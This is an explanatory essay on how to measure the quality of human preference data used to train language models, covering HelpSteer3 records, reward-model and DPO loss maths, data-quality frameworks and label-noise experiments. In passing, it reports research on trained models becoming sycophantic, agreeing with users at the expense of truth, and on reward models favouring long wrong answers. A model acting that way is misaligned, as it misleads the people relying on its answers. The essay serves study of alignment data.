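# What a data quality model for human feedback and preference data should measure

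## Preference data and what they are used for

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This makes the model fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but does not teach it to reliably answer what the user asked, admit ignorance or refuse to help with a crime. Developers teach these behaviors in later rounds of training, called post-training, partly with preference data. These data record which of several model outputs people judge better.

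Preference data usually consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response the annotator judged better. The annotator is usually a person, but sometimes another model. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can also pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

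### A preference record

HelpSteer3 is a public dataset of 40,476 such pairs from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was collected, and the download page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, shows a few records in full. The table shows one of them, with a row for each field that a complete record would have.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
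| Prompt | A request for a JavaScript program that encrypts a line of text: reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters in each word, then insert the word's first letter between each pair of letters |
| Response 1 | A program that attempts all three steps and rejects input of more than 20 words |
| Response 2 | A program that does the first two steps and omits the third, with a long explanation |
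| Label | Response 1 is better |
| Strength of preference | −2, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better); the three annotators gave −1, −3 and −2, each with a short reason |
| Annotator identity | Missing |
| Date | Missing |
| Model behind each response | Missing |
| Instructions to annotators | Missing from the record; Wang and colleagues print them in their paper |

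The annotators agree on which response is better but disagree on how much better it is. The one who gave −3 called Response 1 a complete solution, while the one who gave −1 thought it needed work. Part of the disagreement comes from the prompt, where "first letter" is ambiguous. For the word "dog", the program in Response 1 inserts the first letter of the reversed word and produces "ggogd", but a reader who takes "first letter" to mean that of the original word expects "gdodd". In comments on the same program elsewhere in the dataset, one annotator called the code fully correct and another called that letter a mistake. A "chosen" response is therefore one judged better than the alternative, and it may still be wrong. Lambert notes that both responses in a pair can be wrong and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

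Most public datasets hold less than this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives the minimum as a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier collections lacked graded scores, explanations, annotator identifiers, demographic information, and documentation of the values that annotators had to apply. Each omission makes some check impossible. Without identifiers, for example, nobody can find out whether one severe annotator gave all the −3s. Nor can anyone tell how old the judgements are if the dates are missing.

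I think the instructions given to annotators would be the most important missing field, except that they specify only what annotators should have done. NVIDIA's team told its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. The same label, "better", therefore records a different thing in each dataset.

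A few collections record more detail. Kirk and colleagues link every score, from 1 to 100, to a pseudonymous identifier and a participant profile. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to study strength of preference, has four annotations for each comparison, the time each one took, and separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides 233,319 comparisons from five countries, 44% of them with a written explanation. But Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

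Even the fields that a dataset includes often don't reach the model. The loading script in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* turns any negative score into "Response 1 chosen" and any positive score into "Response 2 chosen", which removes the difference between a −1 and a −3. For a score of zero, it uses Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response and logs a warning.

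### From pairs to a trained model

Suppose that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser) and $r$ for the reward. Then

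$$\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \text{probability that } y_w \text{ wins} = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If one response has a reward of 2.0 and another has a reward of 0.5, the first should win $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%, of comparisons. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the result, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward for the same prompt. The same 82% can come from one hesitant annotator or from a crowd with firm but opposed tastes, and the percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

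A reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs this one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of a loss over all pairs in the dataset $D$:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the label favours the response with the higher reward. If it favours the other response, the loss is 1.70 and the pull on the reward gap is about four and a half times as strong. Pairs whose labels contradict what the model has learned so far pull hardest, and these include wrongly labelled pairs. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of a wrong label in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A user says that board games are a great idea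 for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen response talks about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes new responses to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Unchecked, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score high, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the objective as a quantity to minimise; turned round, the policy $\pi_\theta$ should maximise

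$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The annotators never see the responses that the policy writes at this stage. Their judgement reaches it only through whatever the reward model has generalised from the pairs.

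Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward: a response earns more of it the more likely the policy makes that response, compared with the reference model. Write $\rho(y)$ for the policy's probability of giving the response $y$ to the prompt, divided by the reference model's probability of giving it. The reward is then $\beta\log\rho(y)$, and with this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss becomes

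$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training widens the policy's margin for the chosen response over the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. In this method, the labels act directly on the policy.

### Aligned behaviour, and why chat quality is only part of it

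Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3 and another on the multilingual part, then used each in RLHF to train the same policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The policy's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Yet the multilingual reward model had scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%), which tests whether a reward model ranks correct responses above subtly wrong ones. The English reward model scored higher on JudgeBench, another test of the same skill.

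Response length may have contributed to the Arena Hard gain. The English reward model ranked a short correct response above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. These figures are not enough to determine how much of the gain comes from style, but they are a reason not to treat all of it as improvement.

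Aligned behaviour here means that the trained model is helpful, honest and harmless on tests that were not used in training. Chat benchmarks mostly measure helpfulness. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators had to skip requests for unsafe content and requests for medical, legal or financial advice, whatever the user's intent. Preference pairs collected this way offer little evidence about when a model should refuse, however carefully the annotators worked. Preference labels can also make a model less honest. Lambert lists sycophancy, which is flattering users or agreeing with their stated beliefs at the expense of truth, among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

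Different parts of alignment can also come from different datasets. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which scores several abilities separately and so shows differences that a single average would hide. Models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels, scored highest on chat, those trained on HH-RLHF scored highest on reasoning, and those trained on SafeRLHF scored highest on safety.

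### Training and evaluation

Preference records are also used to evaluate models. Pairs held back from training show whether a reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Votes on the outputs of finished models show which model people prefer. On the public site Arena, for example, voters compare two answers and may declare a tie. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes human preference data as a direct signal of whether benchmark gains improve users' experience.

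Training and evaluation data differ in how they are used, since the same votes can serve as either. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on an NVIDIA model, reports RLHF on a mixture of HelpSteer3, some of Arena's human votes, and synthetic safety data. Which faults are serious depends on the use. If some pairs in a training set are carelessly labelled, a model can still learn the general tendency of the rest. In an evaluation set, a bias towards long answers directly affects the ranking of the models, and a pair already used in training tests only memory.

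### Where human labels still matter in 2026

Much of post-training now uses other signals. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and developers reward the policy for passing the check. For open-ended tasks, they can have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a set of written criteria. This method depends strongly on the quality of the grading model, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. Reinforcement learning on these two kinds of reward is a standard stage of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Models also write preference labels. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and the companies do little to clarify this. For example, OpenAI revealed little about how it built GPT-5.6 beyond broad sources such as users and human trainers,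 according to the newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

Developers still use human comparisons where no automatic check exists, for instance in judging whether a story is engaging. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training one recent model first with checkable rewards, the main stage, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. Human preference pairs are also used to train models that judge responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a score, and whose training data include HelpSteer3 and Arena votes. *C2* (2026) uses preference pairs to train a model that writes rubrics. Errors in the pairs can therefore affect policies whose developers never handled the data.

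*Rufus-Air* (2026) shows how indirectly preference data can be used. Its developers collected no new human labels and took their rewards from an existing open reward model. They needed only prompts, and considered three public preference datasets as sources. The reward rose slowly with HelpSteer3's prompts, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The developers chose the prompts of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Wang and colleagues class as low in quality, partly because of its weak responses and limited quality controls. HH-RLHF can be low in quality and still suit Rufus-Air, because the developers did not use its responses or labels in training.

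Researchers in information systems define data quality as fitness for use and divide it into dimensions such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Measurement theory adds reliability, whether a repeated judgement gives the same result, and validity, whether the judgement captures what it should. One can score a preference dataset on any of these, but it is harder to identify which of its properties, known before training, predict how a model trained on it will behave.

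## How information-systems research defines and measures data quality

"Fitness for use" comes from the literature on product quality, in which the customer judges whether a product is good enough. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied the idea to data, defining high-quality data as data that are fit for use by the people who use them. Companies at the time concentrated on removing errors, but data can be correct and still be of little use. One manufacturer could not pull up all its sales to a single customer because that customer appeared under many numbers.

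Researchers had no agreed list of what to check besides errors. *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations* (Wand and Wang, 1994) tabulates 26 dimensions from earlier work, of which the most cited were accuracy (25 citations), reliability (22) and timeliness (19). Researchers also defined common terms differently. Some used reliability to mean the chance of preventing failures, and others used it to mean the consistency of a system's output. Richard Wang of MIT co-wrote two papers that addressed this confusion. Wang and Strong asked people who work with data what matters to them, while Wand and Wang derived a short list from a theory of what records are for.

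### What data users considered important

Wang and Strong treated data as a product and took their method from market research. They surveyed 25 people who used data at work and 112 MBA students with work experience, asking them to list every attribute of data quality they could think of besides timeliness, accuracy, availability and interpretability. The back of the survey form listed 32 more attributes as prompts. The survey produced 179 attributes.

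They cut the list to 118 attributes for a second survey and mailed it to 1,500 randomly chosen alumni of a large American university's MBA programme. Respondents rated how important each attribute was for the company data they used, such as sales or employee records, from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). Usable answers came from 355 people, or 24% of those the questionnaire reached. They rated "accuracy" and "correct" most important, with averages of 1.77 and 1.82, but considered nearly all the attributes important, as 99 of the 118 averaged 5 or lower.

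Factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents, reduced the 118 attributes to 20 dimensions. If people who care about "readable" data also tend to care about "clear" data, the two attributes are grouped together, in a dimension Wang and Strong named ease of understanding. Unrelated attributes can also be grouped if their ratings happen to be similar, and the study had three respondents per attribute, fewer than usually recommended. Wang and Strong therefore repeated the analysis with different numbers of groups. Fourteen dimensions stayed the same each time, but four that consisted of a single attribute were unstable.

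Twenty dimensions were still too many for practical use, so Wang and Strong grouped them into four categories. They then asked 18 people from industry to sort the dimensions into three to five piles, and used the results to correct the grouping. For example, they had put completeness in the same category as accuracy, but only four people agreed, while 12 put it with relevance to the task. They also dropped five dimensions that people sorted inconsistently and that had not received high ratings: traceability, variety of sources, ease of operation, flexibility and cost-effectiveness. Twelve other people then sorted the remaining 15 dimensions into the four categories, and 81% of their placements matched the corrected grouping.

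| Category | Dimension | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Accuracy | Correct and free of error |
| Intrinsic | Objectivity | Unbiased and impartial |
| Intrinsic | Believability | Credible to users |
| Intrinsic | Reputation | Respected for their source or content |
| Contextual | Value-added | Beneficial to those who use them |
| Contextual | Relevancy | Applicable to the task and helpful for it |
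| Contextual | Timeliness | Of a suitable age for the task |
| Contextual | Completeness | Broad and deep enough for the task |
| Contextual | Appropriate amount | Of a suitable volume |
| Representational | Interpretability | In suitable language and units, with clear definitions |
| Representational | Ease of understanding | Clear and unambiguous |
| Representational | Representational consistency | Always in the same format, and compatible with earlier data |
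| Representational | Concise representation | Compact but to the point |
| Accessibility | Accessibility | Quick and easy to retrieve |
| Accessibility | Access security | Open only to those with permission |

The study established what users of data considered important, but it did not test whether data that do well on these dimensions lead to better decisions. Wang and Strong admit that they have only anecdotal evidence that the framework is useful, though they find it convincing. In one case, managers at an investment firm believed their data were perfect because the records were accurate. When they went through the framework with the people who used the data, they learned that users could not tell where some figures came from, received others too late, and sometimes had to guess the currency. The framework is useful for finding such complaints, but it does not show how much a given improvement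 in timeliness is worth.

Traceability shows why these ratings may not carry over to preference data. Managers using their own firm's sales figures may seldom need to ask where a record came from. But several checks on a preference pair depend on knowing who the annotator was, when they judged the pair and which model wrote each response, and the HelpSteer3 record lacks all three.

### Quality as a match between records and the world

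Wand and Wang start from the purpose of an information system, which is to represent some part of the world. A user can learn about that part by observing it directly or by reading the records. They define a data deficiency as a mismatch between the two views.

We can make this precise by listing every state the world can be in and every state the records can be in. Each state of the world must have at least one state of the records that stands for it, and two different states of the world must never share one, because a reader could not then work back from the record to the world. Wand and Wang derive four dimensions from the ways this match can fail. The last column of the table gives a counterpart in preference data for each.

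| Dimension | Failure | Example from Wand and Wang | Counterpart in preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A state of the world has no possible record | A customer database with no room for addresses outside the US | An annotator finds the responses equally good, but the form has no option for a tie |
| Lack of ambiguity | Two states of the world share one record | A single telephone field that may hold a home or an office number | "Response 1 is better" stands for both a slight and a strong preference |
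| Meaningfulness | A record matches no state of the world | A trading position above a limit that the firm's controls make impossible to exceed | The same response appears as both chosen and rejected |
| Correctness | A record matches the wrong state of the world | An error in data entry | An annotator prefers Response 1 and clicks on Response 2 |

Incompleteness and ambiguity are design faults, so careful annotators cannot make up for them. If a form has no way to express "slightly better", that judgment is lost. Later processing can also make data ambiguous, as NVIDIA's loading script does with HelpSteer3's graded scores.

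These definitions don't depend on any particular use, so they can be compared across applications. But Wand and Wang leave out why people need the data and how they use them, so their definitions specify exactly what makes a record wrong without showing whether the error matters. The two frameworks also disagree about completeness. Wand and Wang treat it as intrinsic to the data, while Wang and Strong's volunteers tied it to the task.

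Wand and Wang also assume that a system's users are the people whose view of the world it captures. A preference dataset captures its annotators' views, but most people who talk to the trained model did not annotate the data.

### From a dimension to a number

A measure puts a number on a dimension, usually between 0 (unacceptable) and 1 (no problems). In 2002, according to *Data quality assessment*, most measures were still ad hoc solutions to specific problems. A few general forms have nevertheless become standard. The simplest is a ratio:

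$$Q = 1 - \frac{\text{number of errors}}{\text{total number of items}}.$$

If 40 out of 1,000 customer addresses are wrong, accuracy is 1 − 40/1,000 = 0.96. Completeness can be calculated the same way by counting missing values, and consistency by counting violations of a rule. The result depends on what counts as an item. If 100 records have ten fields each and 20 of the records contain one wrong field each, accuracy is 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98 when counted by field and 1 − 20/100 = 0.80 when counted by record.

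Some dimensions have several indicators. The believability of a supplier's report might depend on the supplier's reputation, on past experience with its reports and on agreement with other sources. Let these score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. One can take the minimum or a weighted average:

$$Q_{\min} = \min(q_1,\dots,q_n), \qquad Q_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i q_i \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

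If three indicators score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the minimum is 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.77. The minimum is safer if one bad indicator is enough to make the data unusable. The average lets a high score make up for a low one, and someone has to choose the weights.

Timeliness needs a different form, because the same data can be fresh for one purpose and stale for another. Ballou, Wang and colleagues (1994), in *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality*, compare the age of the data with the time for which they stay valid. They call the age currency, and compute it as the time between receiving the data and delivering them to the customer, plus however old the data already were on arrival. They call the period of validity volatility, and measure it as a shelf life. The formula is

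$$\text{Timeliness} = \left[\max\left(1 - \frac{\text{currency}}{\text{volatility}},\; 0\right)\right]^{s}.$$

A three-month-old record with a shelf life of 12 months scores 0.75 if the exponent $s$ is 1. A larger exponent lowers the score more for the same age, so this record scores 0.56 if $s$ is 2 and 0.87 if $s$ is 0.5. After 12 months the score is zero for all three exponents. The name of the first US president has an infinite shelf life and always scores 1. A share price may have a shelf life of a day for a long-term investor but only minutes or seconds for a trader.

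Two of the formula's three inputs are matters of judgement. Ballou and colleagues leave the shelf life to a data manager who consults the users, and they say the exponent depends on the context. For a preference pair, the meaning of age is also uncertain, since a recent pair can be out of date if the model in training has changed.

Ballou and colleagues also describe how to score a result calculated from several inputs. They take a weighted average in which an input gets more weight the more it affects the result. For a result $y = f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, with $T(x_i)$ as the timeliness of each input, one can write it as

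$$T(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,T(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| |x_i|.$$

Suppose a firm subtracts refunds of 10 from sales of 1,000. If the sales figure has a timeliness of 0.9 and the refund figure 0.1, the result has a timeliness of (1,000 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1)/1,010, or 0.89. If the two scores are swapped, the result has a timeliness of only 0.11. The weights depend on how much each input affects the result, so nobody has to choose them by opinion.

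Weighting preference pairs in this way, by their effect on the trained model, would be very useful, but training is far more complicated than subtraction. Ballou and colleagues saw that their calculus would fail for some complex processing, and suggested using simulation instead to find how output quality depends on input quality. The equivalent for preference data is to train models on different versions of a dataset and compare the models' behavior.

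A last formula gives the value of the data to a customer:

$$V_A = V_I\left(w\,DQ^{a} + (1-w)\,T^{b}\right).$$

$V_I$ is the value that perfect data would have, $DQ$ is the score on whichever other dimensions matter, $T$ is timeliness, and $w$, $a$ and $b$ depend on the customer. Suppose perfect data would be worth 100, and the actual data have a $DQ$ of 0.9 and a $T$ of 0.56, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1. A customer who cares equally about $DQ$ and timeliness gets a value of 73, and one who puts a weight of 0.9 on $DQ$ gets 87. The formula expresses fitness for use, since the same data are worth different amounts to different users. Ballou and colleagues offer it as one possible form of the relation between quality and value. For preference data, experiments have to discover that relation.

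### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a standard model of data quality, ISO/IEC 25012, which dates from 2008. It has 15 dimensions, which it terms characteristics. Five are inherent, meaning that they belong to the data themselves:

- Accuracy is the degree to which data represent the true value of what they are meant to describe.
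- Completeness is the degree to which all expected values and related records are present.
- Consistency is freedom from contradiction, within one record or between comparable ones.
- Credibility is the degree to which users regard the data as true and believable.
- Currentness is the degree to which data are of the right age.

The standard qualifies each of these with the phrase "in a specific context of use", so even an inherent characteristic depends partly on the purpose. Three other characteristics, such as recoverability after a failure, depend on the computer system that holds the data. The remaining seven, including traceability, depend on both the data itself and the system. A companion standard from 2015, ISO/IEC 25024, covers how to measure the characteristics.

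Despite agreement on paper, data quality is still defined and measured inconsistently in practice. Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris (2025), in *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice*, read the source code of seven open-source tools for checking data. In these tools, checking "completeness" could mean counting a table's rows or looking for empty cells. They could link the tools' 25 kinds of automatic check to only six of the 15 characteristics, and credibility was not one of them. Matoni, Kesper and Taentzer (2025), in *How to Define the Quality of Data?*, screened more than 8,700 records and found 35 publications with an original definition based on dimensions. These publications did not agree on which dimensions to include or how to define them. Matoni, Kesper and Taentzer advise each field to settle on its own definitions, which is a good reason not to adopt any of the general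 lists unchanged for preference data.

Machine learning now has its own data quality standard, the ISO/IEC 5259 series. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), a paper on data from vehicles, reports that the series defines data quality as meeting an organisation's data requirements for a specific context. This is close to fitness for use, but it refers to the organisation's requirements rather than the individual user's.

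The measures are in part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). It keeps the five inherent characteristics and all the others except confidentiality, then adds nine: auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness. Several of these make sense only for a whole dataset. Reis and colleagues explain that balance concerns how entities or their attributes are distributed, diversity is how much the samples differ, and similarity is how closely they resemble one another. A dataset in which nearly all the prompts ask for computer code could have perfect labels and still do badly on balance and diversity.

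None of the 23 characteristics is specific to labels or to agreement between annotators. Labelling appears in part 4, which describes how an organisation should manage the process. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers common approaches to labelling training data and has a clause on labelling methods and process. It lists labelling as a step in data preparation, followed by a data quality assessment. Its scope also includes reinforcement learning. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but defines no metrics. An organisation can therefore follow the series when collecting labels and still have to decide for itself what to do when two annotators disagree.

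### Assumptions that preference data break

Fitness for use assumes a user who can examine the data and judge whether they are suitable. Wang and Strong's respondents could do this for sales figures. The direct user of a preference dataset is a training algorithm, which cannot judge whether the labels are believable or the format is easy to understand. Developers can judge some things by inspection, such as the documentation, but they can't tell from reading the pairs how honest the trained model will be. Rufus-Air's developers learned by training on HelpSteer3's prompts that the prompts did not suit their model. The assumption fails for the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour, although it still holds for those that concern people who maintain or audit the data.

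The ratio also rests on the idea that one can score records separately and add up the results. Imagine 1,000 preference pairs, 60 of them about dangerous requests, with 50 wrong labels in all. The ratio is 0.95 wherever the errors are. If they are spread evenly, about three of the 60 safety pairs are wrong, and a reward model can still learn the right tendency from the other 57. If all 50 are among the safety pairs, the reward model will learn to prefer the wrong answer when a request is dangerous. Characteristics such as balance and diversity improve on the ratio by describing the dataset as a whole, but they don't measure where the errors are. Scoring records separately still works for faults that have the same meaning in every record, such as a missing date.

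Preference data most seriously violate the assumption that every record has a true value. A customer's address has a true value that anyone can check. Some preference labels do too. If an annotator clicks on the wrong response, the label is an error by the annotator's own standard, and if only one of two programs runs, running them shows which is better. But people may legitimately disagree about which of two stories is more engaging. Wand and Wang's theory partly resolves this problem, because it requires records to match the world as a user perceives it, whether or not the perception is right. Two opposite labels can then both be correct, provided that each is recorded as a particular annotator's judgement.

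A reward model, however, gives each response a single score, regardless of who is asking. Suppose ten careful annotators split six to four over which of two stories they prefer. A check for conflicting labels in one of the tools that Papastergios and colleagues examined would treat this pair as faulty. If the majority's choice counts as the true value, four of the ten labels are errors and the accuracy ratio is 0.6, although nobody made a mistake. The ratio then measures agreement between the annotators.

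## Accuracy of the labels

Whether a preference label is wrong depends on whose judgement the dataset was meant to record. An honest label from a poorly informed annotator is correct as a record of that annotator's opinion, but it may be wrong if the developers wanted an expert's. Developers rarely specify this, so researchers compare the labels with a substitute for the truth.

Gold labels are the most careful substitute, but they are expensive. Gold pairs with an obvious answer can catch careless annotators, but they measure the error rate only on easy pairs. Experts can also relabel a sample. The cheapest option is to score both responses in every pair with a strong reward model and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score.

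*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected earlier measurements of how often preference labels differ from a reference. Crowd workers' labels differed in 19 to 37% of pairs on one benchmark, and reward models' choices differed in 21 to 37% on several others. Researchers now often quote 20 to 40% as the share of noisy labels in real datasets, but these are rates of disagreement, and the reference can be wrong too. If an annotator and a reference each err independently on 15% of pairs, they disagree on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%. If they share a bias, they make the same mistakes, and the labels look more accurate than they are. Agreement among a model's own outputs is no safer a guide to accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that training models to be consistent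 with themselves generally made sycophancy worse.

### Random flips

The simplest model of label noise gives every label the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, whatever the prompt and the responses. If a response truly wins with probability $p$, its observed probability of winning is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.8$ and 20% of labels flipped, $p'$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The reward model learns a gap about half the right size but still favours the right response. Rearranging the formula shows that this holds for any flip rate below one half:

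$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, so noisy labels require more data. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) estimates that, at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a simple class of policies needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same quality as with clean labels, even with a loss that corrects for the noise. That is 2.8 times as many when $\varepsilon$ is 20%, and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

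In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested how well reward models withstand random label flips by reversing 30% of the labels in four datasets and training models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much each model kept of its best accuracy on evaluation pairs.

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
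| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely noise invariant, but these percentages overstate how well the models hold up, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70% and it keeps 78.9% of that, its accuracy falls to 55% and it loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 95% would fall to 66.5%, a much smaller loss.

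As the flip rate rose, the reward models also became less confident, and the probability they gave to the chosen response moved towards 0.5, as the formula predicts. This happened faster with HH-RLHF and LMSYS, perhaps because their labels were already noisier. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from how often it is right. With UltraFeedback it even improved, from 0.183 to 0.086, because the reward model had been overconfident and the noise lowered its confidence.

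### Effects on the trained policy

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly, but training a policy also uses the size of the gap between their rewards. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.5, the policy prefers the better response by 16 to 1 with the true gap of 1.39, but by only 4.5 to 1 with the noisy gap of 0.75. Its chance of giving the worse response of the two rises from 6% to 18%, although the reward model's accuracy on this pair hasn't changed.

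Gao and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used them to label pairs of responses from a much smaller language model, and corrupted some of the labels. They then trained the small model on the pairs with DPO and counted how often its new responses beat its responses from before training. At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels are random.

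Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, found similar losses in newer models, with GPT-5 as the judge. They flipped labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. They then trained policies with DPO, and separately trained reward models, which they used to pick the best of 20 responses. The table shows how often the resulting responses beat those of the starting model.

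| Model and task | Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| | Best of 20 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| | Best of 20 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| | Best of 20 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
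| | Best of 20 | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the DPO policies' results by 16 to 19 points. In one case, the response that the noisy reward model scored highest out of 20 usually lost to the starting model's default output. The damage may have been so large because choosing the highest of many scores tends to select responses that the reward model overrates.

The data in the 0% column already contains some wrong labels, as *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) points out about its own unflipped data. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% at random brings the total to 44%, which is in the range where Gao and colleagues saw win rates collapse. The noisier a dataset is at the start, the fewer additional errors it takes to reach that range.

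These experiments show that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much label noise a policy can tolerate. They measure only whether a judge prefers the policy's responses, not how randomly flipped labels affect honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests.

### Errors that lean one way

Random flips partly cancel out, because some turn a vote for the first response into a vote for the second and others do the reverse. Errors with a common cause, such as a liking for long answers, do not cancel. Suppose that 60 out of 100 careful annotators would prefer a short response to a long one, which gives the short response a reward advantage of ln(60/40) = 0.41. Now let 15 of the 100 labels be wrong:

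| Errors | Votes for the short response | Votes for the long response | Learned advantage of the short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 15% of labels, at random | 57 | 43 | 0.28 |
| 15 labels, all towards the long response | 45 | 55 | −0.20 |

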